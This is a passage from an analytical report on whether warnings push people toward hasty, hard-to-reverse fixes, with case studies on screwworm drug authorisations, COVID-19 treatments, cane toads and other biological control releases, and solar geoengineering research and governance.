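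The lack of a trial therefore did not make the choice of Pandemrix hasty. But health authorities had more than one vaccine to choose from. The USA used vaccines without an adjuvant in 2009 and saw no similar rise in narcolepsy. With hindsight that was the safer choice, but if the pandemic had been as severe as people feared, the extra doses that the adjuvant made possible could have mattered more.

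### Screwworm drugs in 2025 and 2026

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals, often killing them. The USA eradicated it decades ago, but it had been spreading north through Central America and Mexico since 2022. On 18 August 2025 the US health secretary declared a significant potential for a public health emergency. On 24 October the FDA issued its first emergency authorisation for an animal drug. The drug was Credelio, a flea and tick tablet for dogs. "We need to be proactive, not reactive," the FDA commissioner said. FDA's *Animal Drugs for New World Screwworm* explains that the agency thought producing and reviewing the evidence for ordinary approval might take too long.

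The evidence that lotilaner worked came from 11 dogs in Brazil. In *Efficacy of lotilaner against myiasis caused by Cochliomyia hominivorax*, do Vale, Costa and colleagues (2023) gave each dog one dose and counted the larvae, which averaged 35 per animal. After two hours, 80.5% of the larvae had come out of the wounds, and after six hours, 93% had. After 24 hours, all those still in the wounds were dead. The researchers called this 100% efficacy, although the drug had mostly driven larvae out of the wounds, many of them still alive. The study had no untreated group, and two of the researchers worked for the drug's manufacturer.

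A study like this is more convincing than the French one on hydroxychloroquine. Screwworm larvae usually feed for about a week before dropping out, so it is hard to think of a reason other than the treatment why four-fifths would leave within two hours. COVID-19 patients, by contrast, clear the virus on their own at very different speeds, so a study of them needs a comparison group.

The evidence for cats was thinner. FDA's *Freedom of Information Summary EUA 006664* (2025) cites the same 11 dogs and two cats in Malaysia that had a different species of screwworm. The agency based its safety assessment on the drug's earlier approval against fleas and ticks. FDA's *Freedom of Information Summary EUA 006662* (2025) states that nobody had evaluated the tablet in puppies under eight weeks old, but includes them because an untreated infestation can be fatal. The drug's known side effects include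 tremors and seizures.

The fly reached Texas in early June 2026, more than seven months after the first authorisation. Xinhua's *U.S. FDA issues authorization for first generic animal drug* (2026) reports that the government had confirmed nine cases in animals in Texas and New Mexico by 11 June. FDA's *New World Screwworm*, an information page for veterinarians, now lists 15 emergency authorisations and three *conditional approvals*. No drug has full approval against the fly. A conditional approval gives the manufacturer up to five years to prove that the drug works. An emergency authorisation has no such deadline and lasts as long as the declaration, unless the FDA revokes it.

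Authorising Credelio early was a reasonable decision. Very few dogs would need it before the screwworm fly arrived, the danger to those that did was severe, and veterinarians could already prescribe it off-label because the FDA had approved it for fleas. The agency did less with the time it had before the fly arrived. In January 2026 it published a list of the most pressing gaps in the evidence for screwworm drugs, but said it had no money for the research. A controlled study in Brazil would not have been a major project, because the fly is common there and the result takes a day.

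Authorisations also tend to widen. In June the FDA authorised a generic drug, nitenpyram, to treat infested dogs and cats, and noted that it wears off too quickly to prevent infestation. In September the FDA (2026) revised the authorisation to cover prevention as well. But FDA's *Dear Veterinarian Letter* (2026) warns that overusing these drugs could breed resistant parasites, so careless treatment of one animal could harm others later.

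### The forecast or the promotion?

The FDA used the same emergency power for hydroxychloroquine, plasma and the COVID-19 vaccines, so early authorisation alone doesn't explain why some of these measures turned out so much better than others. Results were best where researchers had arranged a comparison before widespread use and counted deaths or cases of disease. Hydroxychloroquine came into wide use on the basis of virus test results, and plasma on the basis of a comparison between two groups that had both received it.

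Britain and the USA faced the same virus with similar warnings, so the forecast can't explain the difference either. On 1 April 2020 Britain's chief medical officers urged doctors to enrol patients in trials and strongly discouraged them from using unproven treatments outside trials. In the USA, according to Law360's *Malaria Meds Don't Cure Virus, May Hinder Gilead Drug* (2020), President Donald Trump was calling hydroxychloroquine a "game changer" without evidence.

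BioPharma Dive reports that Rick Bright, who ran the government agency that formally requested the authorisation, called it a compromise to "rein in" the administration's promotion of the drug. Bright is not a neutral witness, since he lost his post that April and complained that this was retaliation for resisting political pressure. But his account fits the terms of the authorisation, which were narrower than the publicity suggested.

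Political promotion was only part of the reason doctors used hydroxychloroquine. Doctors in China and South Korea were using it without encouragement from Trump, and American doctors were already prescribing it widely when the FDA authorised it. The warning made doctors desperate for any treatment. Promotion probably did more than the warning to make hydroxychloroquine the favourite and to spread its use outside trials, though nobody can say how much of that use would have happened anyway.

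Plasma followed a similar course. The day before the FDA authorised it, Trump accused the agency of holding up treatments for political reasons. The announcement came the day before his party's convention.

Russia went further and registered its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 after trials in 76 people. A later trial reported 91.6% efficacy, though outside scientists questioned the data. Even if that figure is right, the registration was hasty, because large trials were feasible and other countries were already running them.

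Trump also wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. By then the large trials had enrolled many volunteers and the FDA had published its two-month rule, so any attempt to rush the decision would have been obvious. The agency authorised the first vaccine five weeks after the election.

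## What do predators released against invasive pests show?

The FDA could revoke hydroxychloroquine's authorisation when later evidence weighed against the drug, but an animal released into the wild is much harder to take back.

*Biological control* means releasing a predator, parasite or other living enemy of a pest to reduce its numbers. Hoddle explains in *Restoring Balance* that a species that reaches a new country often becomes a pest partly because it has left its natural enemies behind. Entomologists therefore usually search the pest's home range for an enemy that specialises in it, test that enemy in quarantine, and release some to breed. An early success came in California, where growers had fought the cottony cushion scale, an Australian insect, for two decades. According to Worldcrunch, scientists released an Australian beetle against it in April 1889, and the infestation was over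 by the end of the year.

A natural enemy released against a pest spreads by itself, and an effective one can keep working for decades at almost no cost. But a released enemy can also harm species other than the pest, which biologists call a *non-target effect*, and Hoddle describes the resulting change to the food web as permanent. The option value of testing first is therefore likely to be high.

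### The cane toad

From the 1880s, beetle grubs ate the roots of Queensland's sugar cane. PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia* reports that up to 13 native species were responsible, and that growers pressured the state into setting up a Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations in 1900. The bureau's entomologists tried insecticides, soil fumigants, parasitic fungi and new ways of farming. Some showed promise but cost too much.

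Then they heard about a large South American toad. Sugar cane scientists had taken it to Puerto Rico in the early 1920s, and in 1932 Raquel Dexter presented a study of its diet there to an international sugar congress. Wolcott summarises her results in *What the Giant Surinam Toad, Bufo marinus L., Is Eating Now*. She examined the stomachs of 300 toads from 18 places and found that scarab beetles, the family that includes the cane pests, made up 43.3% of their food. In *The Present Status of White Grub Parasites in Puerto Rico* (1934), Wolcott gave the toad almost all the credit for turning the grubs from a major pest into a rarity. He acknowledged that growers had also switched to different varieties of cane, but he didn't compare fields that had toads with fields that had none.

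Dexter's dissections proved that toads ate beetles but couldn't show how many beetles were left or whether the cane grew better. Diet was a stand-in for the result growers cared about, as extra heartbeats had been for deaths.

Queensland's beetles also behaved differently from Puerto Rico's. *Toad Army Lands* (Miller, 2012) quotes a 1935 newspaper article that described the difference. The Puerto Rican beetle went back into the soil every morning, which gave toads a regular chance to catch it. The Queensland greyback beetle spent about 14 days in the trees before coming down to lay its eggs. The article concluded that only further observation, once the toad "has established itself in numbers", could show whether it would control the beetles, but by then it would be too late to remove the toad.

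Cane Toads in Oz's *Debunking myths about cane toad impact* explains that the scientists hoped the toads would catch beetles laying eggs on the ground, and rejects the popular story that they forgot beetles can fly. A more basic problem was that these beetles were native. They had never left their natural enemies behind, so the usual reason for expecting an imported enemy to control them didn't apply.

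In June 1935 Reginald Mungomery, an entomologist at the bureau, went to Hawaii to collect toads. Sources disagree about how many he imported. A Brisbane newspaper that Miller quotes reported 100, with no deaths on the way. The Encyclopedia of Australian Science gives 102, and the North Queensland Register's *Cane toads introduced* gives 101. According to the Queensland Historical Atlas' *Introducing the cane toad*, Mungomery and two colleagues caught 51 toads of each sex, and one male died during the voyage. The best figures are therefore 102 shipped and 101 landed, and the newspaper probably rounded.

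The toads reached the bureau's research farm on 22 June and soon bred. The bureau released 2,400 of their young on 19 August, 58 days after the toads arrived. PestSmart quotes the historian Peter Griggs, who found no evidence that the entomologists had tested whether the toads ate the local cane beetles. Nobody assessed the risk to wildlife. The plan seems not to have allowed for such tests, because the Taranaki Daily News' *Sugar Cane Pests* (1935) reported in March that the first generation would go straight into infested areas.

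Mungomery knew that biological control could go wrong. He warned in a 1934 article that a false step could upset "the whole biological balance" (quoted in Shine and Phillips, 2014, *Unwelcome and unpredictable*).

The release was hasty by this report's definition. The grubs had been damaging crops for about 50 years, so spending another year or two on tests in an enclosure would have meant only that growers bore familiar losses for that much longer. Even a simple feeding trial with greyback beetles would have been informative.

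Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist from New South Wales, objected publicly, warning that the toad "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". Nigel Turvey, who wrote a book about the toad, reports in Live Science's *Everyone Agreed* that other scientists accused Froggatt of "an incurable bias". Australia's main scientific body, the sugar industry and the Queensland government supported the toad.

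Froggatt persuaded the federal health department to ban further releases. PestSmart dates the ban to December 1935, but Miller quotes a report of growers protesting against it on 29 November. Queensland's premier appealed to the prime minister, who lifted the ban in September 1936.

The bureau could have used the ban as a trial by comparing cane in the few districts where toads were already loose with cane elsewhere, though the toads might have needed several seasons to become numerous. According to *Australia's Amphibian Apocalypse* (Onfray, 2025), a blog post that draws on Turvey's book, Mungomery instead used dissections showing what the toads had eaten to argue for lifting the ban.

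By 1947 the bureau's director admitted that the toad had "not been of much use" against cane beetles, though he thought it had controlled another pest, the beetle borer. Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020), in *A famous failure*, found that sugar production didn't rise significantly after the releases. They suggest the toads may even have helped the cane beetles by eating ants and poisoning lizards that preyed on the beetles.

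The toad's poison has killed many native predators. The National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads* says the toad is spreading west at 40 to 60 kilometres a year, and quotes a 2010 government statement that a nationwide control method is unlikely ever to exist. Turvey notes that the first survey of the toad's effects on wildlife appeared only in 1975, 40 years after the release.

### The rosy wolfsnail and the flatworm

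The giant African snail, a crop pest, became established in Hawaii in 1936. According to *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs* (Christensen, Cowie and colleagues, 2021), government and industry bodies began looking for predators in 1947, and Hawaii eventually released 17 species of predatory snail. At least three became established, including the rosy wolfsnail, which officials then introduced on many other islands.

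Biologists who study snails and other molluscs objected from the start, predicting that the predators would probably destroy the native snails and fail to control the pest. They were largely right. Christensen and colleagues found no demonstration that the wolfsnail had ever controlled the giant African snail, but they consider it probably the main cause of many extinctions, especially in Hawaii and French Polynesia. On the Polynesian island of Moorea, where officials released it in 1977, all seven native species of *Partula* tree snail had disappeared from the wild within about ten years. Agricultural authorities were still introducing the wolfsnail to new island groups into the 1990s.

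The predatory snails that officials spread across an ocean as "rosy wolfsnails" later turned out to belong to at least two species, so officials had not known exactly what they were releasing.

Some places turned to a flatworm from New Guinea, *Platydemus manokwari*, which also eats snails. People credited it with reducing giant African snail numbers in the Philippines, the Maldives and elsewhere. Christensen and colleagues consider these reports anecdotal because nobody had properly surveyed the snails before and after the flatworm arrived. Giant African snail populations have also crashed in places without a new predator, so a decline alone is weak evidence that the flatworm caused it.

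The flatworm's harm is better documented. On Chichijima, a Japanese island, it drove most of the native *Mandarina* snails to extinction and has nearly wiped out the wolfsnails too. But most of its introductions around the world were probably accidental, so its record is only partly evidence about biological control.

### Did a warning cause the haste?

Neither story fits the three causal checks well. The beetles and the giant snails were already eating crops when officials decided to act, so the pressure came from damage that farmers could see rather than from a new forecast that made the danger look worse. The change in Queensland was news of a remedy, which reached the bureau after the 1932 congress. Growers then pressed for its use. An imported moth had recently brought the prickly pear cactus under control, which made biological control look dependable.

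On the third check, there is no sign that entomologists skipped tests because a forecast had left them too little time. The two cases therefore provide little evidence about whether better forecasts cause haste, but they do show what can happen when people under pressure use a fix they can't reverse.

The most important forecasts were about the unintended harm the released predators would cause. Froggatt and the malacologists predicted that harm, and officials overruled them. A more accurate estimate of the beetle damage would not have changed that.

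### How often releases work and how often they do harm

The toad and the wolfsnail are famous because their releases went so badly. Hajek, Hurley and colleagues, in *Exotic biological control agents*, cite a database of 7,094 introductions up to 2006, involving 2,677 species of insects and other invertebrates. Messing and Wright (2006), in *Biological control of invasive species*, and Hoddle give estimates of how often such releases succeed.

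| Outcome | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The released enemy became established | About 1 in 3 attempts | Messing and Wright |
| It completely controlled the pest | 16% of attempts | Messing and Wright |
| It fully controlled an insect or other arthropod pest | 10% of programmes | Hoddle |
| It attacked at least one other species, Hawaii | 22% of 243 species released | Hajek and colleagues |
| It attacked at least one other species, North America | 16% of 313 parasitoids | Hajek and colleagues |
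| It measurably harmed native biodiversity | 8 of more than 2,000 species released against arthropods | Hajek and colleagues |

(A parasitoid is an insect whose young grow in or on another insect and kill it.)

Most releases fail to control the pest, but the successes can be valuable enough to pay for the failures. Hoddle cites ten Australian-funded projects that together returned about 13 times their cost, although only four were documented successes. Messing and Wright describe the control of the cassava mealybug, which had destroyed up to half of a staple crop that 200 million people in Africa depended on. They credit the project with saving millions of lives, so a long delay could have led to many deaths.

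The 16% and 22% figures overstate serious damage, because an insect that occasionally attacks a native species may not reduce its population. The eight cases of measured harm are only 0.4% of the 2,000 species released, but few researchers have looked for harm. Hoddle reports that only about 1.5% of projects have data on which species the released enemy attacks in the wild. If that share applied to the 2,000 species, researchers would have studied about 30 of them, and eight would be 27%. That is almost certainly too high, since researchers tend to study the releases they are already worried about. The true rate could be almost anywhere between 0.4% and 27%.

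A count of harmful releases also doesn't measure how bad each one was. The eight cases exclude toads and snails because that review covered only insects. Christensen and colleagues link the wolfsnail and the flatworm to the extinction of hundreds of snail species, a loss that may well exceed the damage from all 2,000 insect releases combined. A low average rate of harm is therefore weak evidence that it would be safe to release a predator that eats almost anything.

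### Testing what an enemy will attack

Since the 1980s, concern about native wildlife has made *host-range testing* a standard step in many countries. Researchers list species that the enemy might attack, starting with the pest's close relatives and adding species that share its habitat or are rare or useful. They then run two main tests in quarantine. In a no-choice test, they cage the enemy with only a listed species. If it still doesn't attack that species, that is good evidence of safety. In a choice test, they offer it the pest as well, to see which it prefers.

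Messing and Wright compare two wasps to show how much practice changed. In 1934 entomologists brought a wasp to Hawaii to attack the pepper weevil, almost certainly without testing it on other species. It killed many kinds of insect, including one that Hawaii used to control weeds. In 2003 Messing and Wright proposed releasing a different wasp against the Mediterranean fruit fly. In quarantine it never successfully attacked any of the other flies they offered, including three pests, a useful species and a native one. After more than two years of work, they still couldn't get a permit.

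The tests can mislead because a caged insect may attack a species it would never meet in the wild, or ignore one it would attack if it were starving or had evolved. Safety tests also don't show whether the insect will control the pest. In 2000 Australia released a French fly against a pest snail after finding that the fly attacked few other species. Christensen and colleagues report that the fly failed to control the snail, that scientists had misidentified the fly, and that the snails had come from Morocco or the Iberian Peninsula instead of France.

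The safety record seems to have improved. Worldcrunch cites a 2020 study of insects and other organisms released against weeds. Nearly 20% of those released before 1960 had attacked plants other than their targets, compared with about 5% of those released between 2009 and 2016. Part of that fall may be because people have had less time to notice problems with the newer ones.

Biologists disagree about how much credit regulation deserves for making biological control safer. Sheppard, Paynter and colleagues (2020), in *The Application of Classical Biological Control for the Management of Established Invasive Alien Species*, say the worst early cases date from a time without regulation, and argue that rigorous risk assessment from the 1950s made unexpected harm very rare. Christensen and colleagues reply that this misrepresents what happened with snails. Hawaii had a regulatory system from 1944,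 and trained entomologists introduced the wolfsnail under government authority. The people applying the rules didn't know enough about snails or didn't listen to those who did.

### The case that caution has gone too far

The number of new releases has fallen since the 1980s, and some biologists think regulators now stop too many good ones. Worldcrunch reports that testing and permits in the USA can take three to 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million. It also cites Hariet Hinz and colleagues, who identified several past successes that today's stricter rules would probably have blocked.

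Their strongest argument is that refusing a release leaves the pest in place. Farmers may spray more insecticide, which also kills native species, or the pest may destroy what regulators were trying to protect. In 2005 a wasp reached Hawaii and began killing the native wiliwili tree. Researchers found an enemy of the wasp in Africa, tested it, and got permission to release it in 2008. Mark Wright, the ecologist who worked on the fruit fly wasp, thinks the tree might otherwise be extinct by now. Christensen and colleagues, among the sharpest critics of biological control, also count this release as a success with no known harm.

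The wiliwili case supports faster permits more than weaker tests, since researchers tested the natural enemy in about three years. Fear of unintended harm is also only one reason releases have declined. Hajek and colleagues point out that international rules on sharing the benefits of biological resources have made it harder to export natural enemies from their home countries.

### New Zealand's samurai wasp

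New Zealand used a forecast to start testing early. The brown marmorated stink bug, an East Asian insect that damages fruit and vegetables, had spread through much of North America and Europe by the 2010s. Inspectors kept finding it in cargo bound for New Zealand, and in early 2018 officials turned away infested ships carrying cars from Japan. The bug hadn't established itself in the country, but there was good reason to think it would.

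One of the stink bug's natural enemies is the samurai wasp, which lays its eggs inside the stink bug's eggs. New Zealand researchers tested the wasp in quarantine on other shield bugs, the stink bug's family, and found that it could develop in the eggs of most of the species tested, including native ones. A council of growers' groups and government agencies then applied for permission to use it. In August 2018 New Zealand's Environmental Protection Authority decided that the likely benefits outweighed the risk to native insects and approved the wasp, on condition that nobody release it unless the stink bug turned up in the country.

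The condition matters because releasing the wasp before the stink bug arrived would have done no good. With no stink bugs to attack, the wasp would have died out or lived on other shield bugs. Approving the wasp early but not releasing it avoided harming those other bugs and still saved time. If testing and approval took three years and began only after the stink bug arrived, it would have three years to spread first. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, New Zealand tested the wasp while the danger was unlikely to come, so it gave up very little protection by testing first.

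This case passes the first two causal checks, since the warning came before the application and was the reason for it. On the third check, the warning led people to carry out a test they might otherwise have put off. The condition on release also resembles the automatic trigger that critics of the 1976 vaccination campaign wanted.

The USA had less control over whether to release the samurai wasp. Researchers there had been testing it in quarantine for several years when, in 2014, they found wild ones in Maryland that had apparently arrived by accident. The wasp could also reach New Zealand by accident before the country chooses to release it. Laboratory tests can't show how well it would control the stink bug there or how many native shield bugs it would kill.

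## Are climate warnings pushing sunlight reflection towards early use?

*Sunlight reflection* means cooling the planet by sending a little more of the sun's energy back into space. It is also called solar geoengineering or solar radiation modification. The most studied method is to spray tiny particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Nobody has yet done this on a scale that could affect the climate.

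Unlike cane toads, sulphur particles sprayed to reflect sunlight don't multiply after release. The University of Chicago's *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane* (2026) explains that they fall out of the stratosphere within about two years, so spraying has to continue for as long as people want the cooling.

### How the particles would cool the planet

Aircraft would release a sulphur gas, which would turn into droplets of sulphuric acid that scatter sunlight. Reflecting about 1% of incoming sunlight would lower the average temperature by roughly 1 °C.

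Volcanoes have shown that the basic mechanism works. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about half a degree for a year or two.

Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, consider a programme that would cool the planet by 1 °C by 2050. It would need 1 to 10 million tonnes of sulphur a year, or 2 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, the upper end of which is more than Pinatubo emitted. This would take up to several hundred aircraft able to carry heavy loads unusually high, and no such aircraft exists. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* estimates that the fleet would take many years to develop and cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

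A volcanic eruption is an imperfect test of sunlight reflection because it releases its sulphur in a single burst. With continuous spraying, new sulphur would condense on existing particles and make them larger. Larger particles reflect less light for their weight and fall sooner. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) reports that climate models disagree by about a factor of two on how much cooling a given amount of sulphur would produce. About 40% of that disagreement comes from how the models treat particle formation and growth.

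### Rain, ozone and sudden warming

According to Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, models consistently show that cooling could start within months. Their rainfall projections are much less consistent, and in some regions they differ even on whether rainfall would increase or decrease. Greenhouse gases and reflected sunlight affect evaporation differently, so a programme that restored an earlier average temperature would not restore the earlier rainfall. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* lists shifts in monsoons and stress on ecosystems as possible results, though some regional effects could be beneficial.

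The global average is a poor guide to any one place, so some scientists model single regions. For example, Inés Camilloni of the University of Buenos Aires and her colleagues have studied the rivers of South America's La Plata basin.

Even full-scale spraying would not answer the rainfall question quickly. Suppose that a region's rainfall typically varies by 15% from year to year, and that scientists compare the years before spraying with the years after. To be reasonably sure that a change is real, they need it to be about twice its standard error, which requires

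years on each side = 8 × (yearly variation ÷ change)²

A 10% change in rainfall would take 18 years of spraying to detect, and a 5% change would take 72. Scientists could detect a change sooner by combining rainfall records with models, but the models disagree with each other.

Sulphate particles would also affect the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The particles' surfaces speed up reactions that destroy ozone, and the particles warm the stratosphere by absorbing some heat.

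The best-known danger is *termination shock*, the rapid warming that would follow if a long-running programme stopped suddenly. Spraying doesn't remove carbon dioxide, so the warming it had offset would return within years. Horton and colleagues note that cooling at 0.5 °C per decade would be more than twice as fast as the planet is now warming. If 1 °C of offset warming returned in ten years, that warming would therefore be more than four times as fast as today's.

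The shock from stopping a programme depends on how much warming it has been offsetting. If it had offset only 0.1 °C, stopping it would change temperatures by about as much as they normally vary from one year to the next. In the early years, spraying would therefore be much easier to reverse than the release of an animal, but it would become harder to stop safely as emissions continued and the offset warming grew.

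### The argument for an emergency brake

Supporters of emergency use want sunlight reflection to be ready in case emissions cuts fail. The start-up Stardust Solutions argues that humanity may eventually need an "emergency brake" (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Luke Iseman, co-founder of a smaller company called Make Sunsets, goes further, saying in Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*, "We shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it."

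The argument has some merit. Horton (2015), in *The Emergency Framing of Solar Geoengineering*, accepts that sunlight reflection, if it works, appears to be the only climate measure that could act at short notice. But he wants people to stop presenting it as an emergency measure, partly because scientists have never agreed on what a climate emergency is.

The most plausible candidate is crossing a *tipping point*, a threshold past which a change sustains itself. One example is the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of ocean currents that keeps northern Europe mild. Horton cites a 2013 assessment by the UN's climate science panel, which judged that none of about ten plausible tipping points was simultaneously likely, abrupt and highly damaging.

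Even if an emergency is real, people may recognise it too late. Tim Lenton, a climate scientist who studies tipping points, notes that parts of the climate system respond slowly to greenhouse gases. An ice sheet can pass its tipping point long before most of its ice has melted. By the time the damage is obvious enough for governments to declare an emergency, cooling the planet may no longer reverse it.

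Other critics worry more about politics. The geographer Mike Hulme wrote in 2014 that climate emergencies are "made, not discovered", so it matters who announces them and why. Horton adds that emergency powers have a poor record, citing India in 1975–77, when the government used an emergency to restrict civil and political rights.

In 2015 Jana Sillmann and her co-authors, including Lenton, Hulme and Horton, argued in *Nature Climate Change* that climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate. Several of these critiques share authors, so they are less independent than they might seem. Horton does not oppose all use of sunlight reflection. He prefers "peak shaving", in which governments slowly add a modest amount of cooling while they cut emissions, then reduce it as emissions fall.

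Lenton's point about timing has held up better than the claim that no dangerous tipping point is likely. Martin, Elliott and van Osdol (2026), in *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026*, report that the gap between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off has doubled or tripled since 2000, and that Iceland declared a collapse of the AMOC a national security threat in 2025. They raise money for work on such risks, so they have an interest in emphasizing the danger, and Iceland's declaration isn't evidence that a collapse is near. Still, an assessment from 2013 is no longer enough to dismiss the danger.

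### What an earlier warning would change

Lenton sees some hope of spotting a tipping point before it arrives. A system that is close to one tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose a fraction φ of each year's disturbance remains the following year, and fresh random shocks with variance σ² arrive every year. The variance of the system's fluctuations is then

σ² ÷ (1 − φ²)

If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from about 1.3σ² to 5.3σ², a fourfold increase that scientists could look for. Lenton thinks the best prospects are in parts of the climate that respond quickly, such as monsoons and Arctic sea ice. Slower recovery suggests that the threshold is getting closer, but scientists can't tell from it when the threshold will be crossed.

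The date of the tipping point matters a lot for deciding whether to skip research. Suppose that building the aircraft takes eight years and doing adequate research takes ten, and that both start today. A government that didn't wait for the research could start spraying in year 8 instead of year 10, gaining only two years of cooling. If the tipping point comes in year 5, neither plan cools the planet in time. If it comes in year 20, there is probably time for both the research and the cooling.

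Building aircraft before the research is finished would resemble the American decision in 2020 to manufacture Covid vaccines before the trials had ended. Building the aircraft early carries an extra risk, because the owners and staff of an expensive fleet would have a reason to want it used. Skipping research could also save more time near the poles, because particles could be released at lower altitudes there, using modified aircraft, according to SRM360. The temptation to skip it may therefore be strongest in the Arctic, where several of the feared tipping points lie.

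The effect of a better warning depends largely on its lead time. A credible warning 15 or 20 years ahead is a good reason to pay for research now. A warning that the AMOC will collapse next year would create enormous pressure to act, although spraying could do little by then.

Panic would also affect how governments used scientific advice. *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (Möller and Young, 2026) draws on studies of the COVID-19 pandemic, when politicians could "shop around" among disagreeing scientists for one who supported a policy they had already chosen. A government that wanted to start spraying could probably find a model that predicted good results for its own region.

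### The Reykjavik summit

In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), part of the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, organised the meeting. ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* describes the participants as people working to predict, prepare for and prevent catastrophic climate risks.

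The attendees met partly because of new warnings and partly because they despaired of climate policy. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) cites the UN's acknowledgement that keeping warming below 1.5 °C is out of reach. ARC's director, Joshua Elliott, told the reporter that the world had passed every threshold at which the existing approach could still lead to a safe climate, and he called Donald Trump's second election "a nail in the coffin".

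Martin, Elliott and colleagues estimate that less than 0.1% of climate philanthropy funds work on extreme risks. They want donors to pay for the early science so that governments will eventually provide the money and authority that deploying sunlight reflection would require. They therefore see research as a possible route to use, though they present it as a way to give society options.

Some participants were uneasy. DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions* describes pressure from some people in the field to move faster with fewer constraints. It was written by two staff members of a non-profit that promotes wider participation in decisions about sunlight reflection, and it also notes that people from the Global South and climate-vulnerable communities made up a small share of participants.

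### Stardust and its particles

Stardust, founded in 2023, has raised $75 million and hopes to sell its sunlight reflection technology to governments. Hiar (2026) reports in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* that the company pitched investors in 2023 on a plan for full global deployment as soon as 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. Stardust says the pitch no longer reflects its thinking. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* reports that the company has tested equipment outdoors with materials such as air-show smoke, but has no current plans for more outdoor tests.

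In May 2026 Stardust revealed that its particles are tiny spheres of amorphous silica, a common food additive. A second version has a core of calcium carbonate. In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, Sandro Vattioni of ETH Zurich says that solid particles could heat the stratosphere less than sulphate does. But he adds that it took decades of international research to work out how natural sulphate affects ozone, and that a new material would need a similar effort.

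Ali Akherati of the research organisation Reflective notes that Stardust measured its particles' chemistry at room temperature, far from stratospheric conditions. He also expects sulphuric acid to coat the particles in the air, which would give them many of the problems of sulphate. David Keith of the University of Chicago, a long-standing supporter of research, praises some of the work. But he thinks the company is still a few orders of magnitude away from a practical way to disperse the particles, and that it would be very hard to justify starting with anything except sulphate.

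These criticisms show how a warning could favour the wrong fix, though they don't prove that the particles are dangerous. The company behind silica has investors to repay and a Washington lobbying firm, which could help silica win support over sulphate even though sulphate has been studied through volcanic eruptions.

*Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Stardust has published its own safety guidelines. Shuchi Talati, who runs DSG, objects that a company cannot define safety for itself and then certify that it has met the definition. More recently, Kushnir (2026) argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would require. That aim is sensible, but Amyad Spector, a founder of Stardust, co-wrote the article.

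### A ten-year research plan

In September 2026 Reflective published a roadmap of 45 research activities. It borrows the structure of clinical trials, in which researchers learn what they can on a small scale before moving to a larger and possibly riskier one. Gruener describes four phases:

| Phase | Main work | Expected cut in uncertainty about cooling per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Models, laboratory studies and existing observations | Not given |
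| 1 | Outdoor releases of about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in total, to see how particles form and grow | About 25% |
| 2 | A larger, sustained release, to see how winds carry the particles | About two-thirds, including phase 1 |
| 3 | Slow, monitored cooling that operators could pause or reverse | Not given |

Before phases 2 and 3, independent reviewers would check the evidence against criteria agreed in advance. If the evidence did not meet the criteria, researchers would repeat the work or stop. The 1976 vaccination campaign lacked this kind of rule.

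Gruener estimates that a well-informed decision on phase 3 would require at least ten years and $370 million of research. That research could not finish before 2036, a year after the date in Stardust's old pitch. A government that had followed Stardust's schedule would have been using the particles before a feasible test programme could finish.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that models predict between 0.5 °C and 1 °C of cooling from a given amount of sulphur. If the cuts in uncertainty apply to the width of that range, phase 1 would narrow it to between 0.56 and 0.94 °C, and phase 2 to between 0.67 and 0.83 °C. That would be real progress in predicting cooling, but the effect on regional rainfall would probably remain much less certain, because natural variation hides small changes.

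Some scientists are already fairly confident about solar geoengineering. *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) reports that a leading scientist argued on 21 September for treating the technology as a serious option. Finding no risk bad enough to rule it out is a reason to keep studying it, but doesn't establish that the benefits would exceed the harm.

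### Who could act alone?

Horton and colleagues think that very few countries or companies could cool the planet on their own, which would make the unilateralist's curse a less serious problem than if dozens could. They identify ten countries able to build the aircraft for their 1 °C programme: the USA, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, Britain, France and Germany. Aerospace companies depend heavily on their governments, so they would be unlikely to build such a fleet against official wishes. Only the USA and China would be powerful enough to continue despite strong objections from other countries.

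Harvard's Salata Institute, which hosts the paper, similarly reports in *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* adds that even powerful countries would face constraints that reduce their incentive to act alone.

Those conclusions apply to a fast, global programme, which Horton and colleagues don't consider sensible. More countries could carry out a smaller or polar scheme. Möller and Young also object to treating reckless states as exceptions, because rivalry between great powers is now normal. They note that questions in US congressional hearings have often been about whether rivals are working on the technology, not about how it might help the climate. A country could therefore rush to use the technology because of a forecast about another country's plans, even if its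 climate forecasts had not changed.

### Would banning research prevent rash use?

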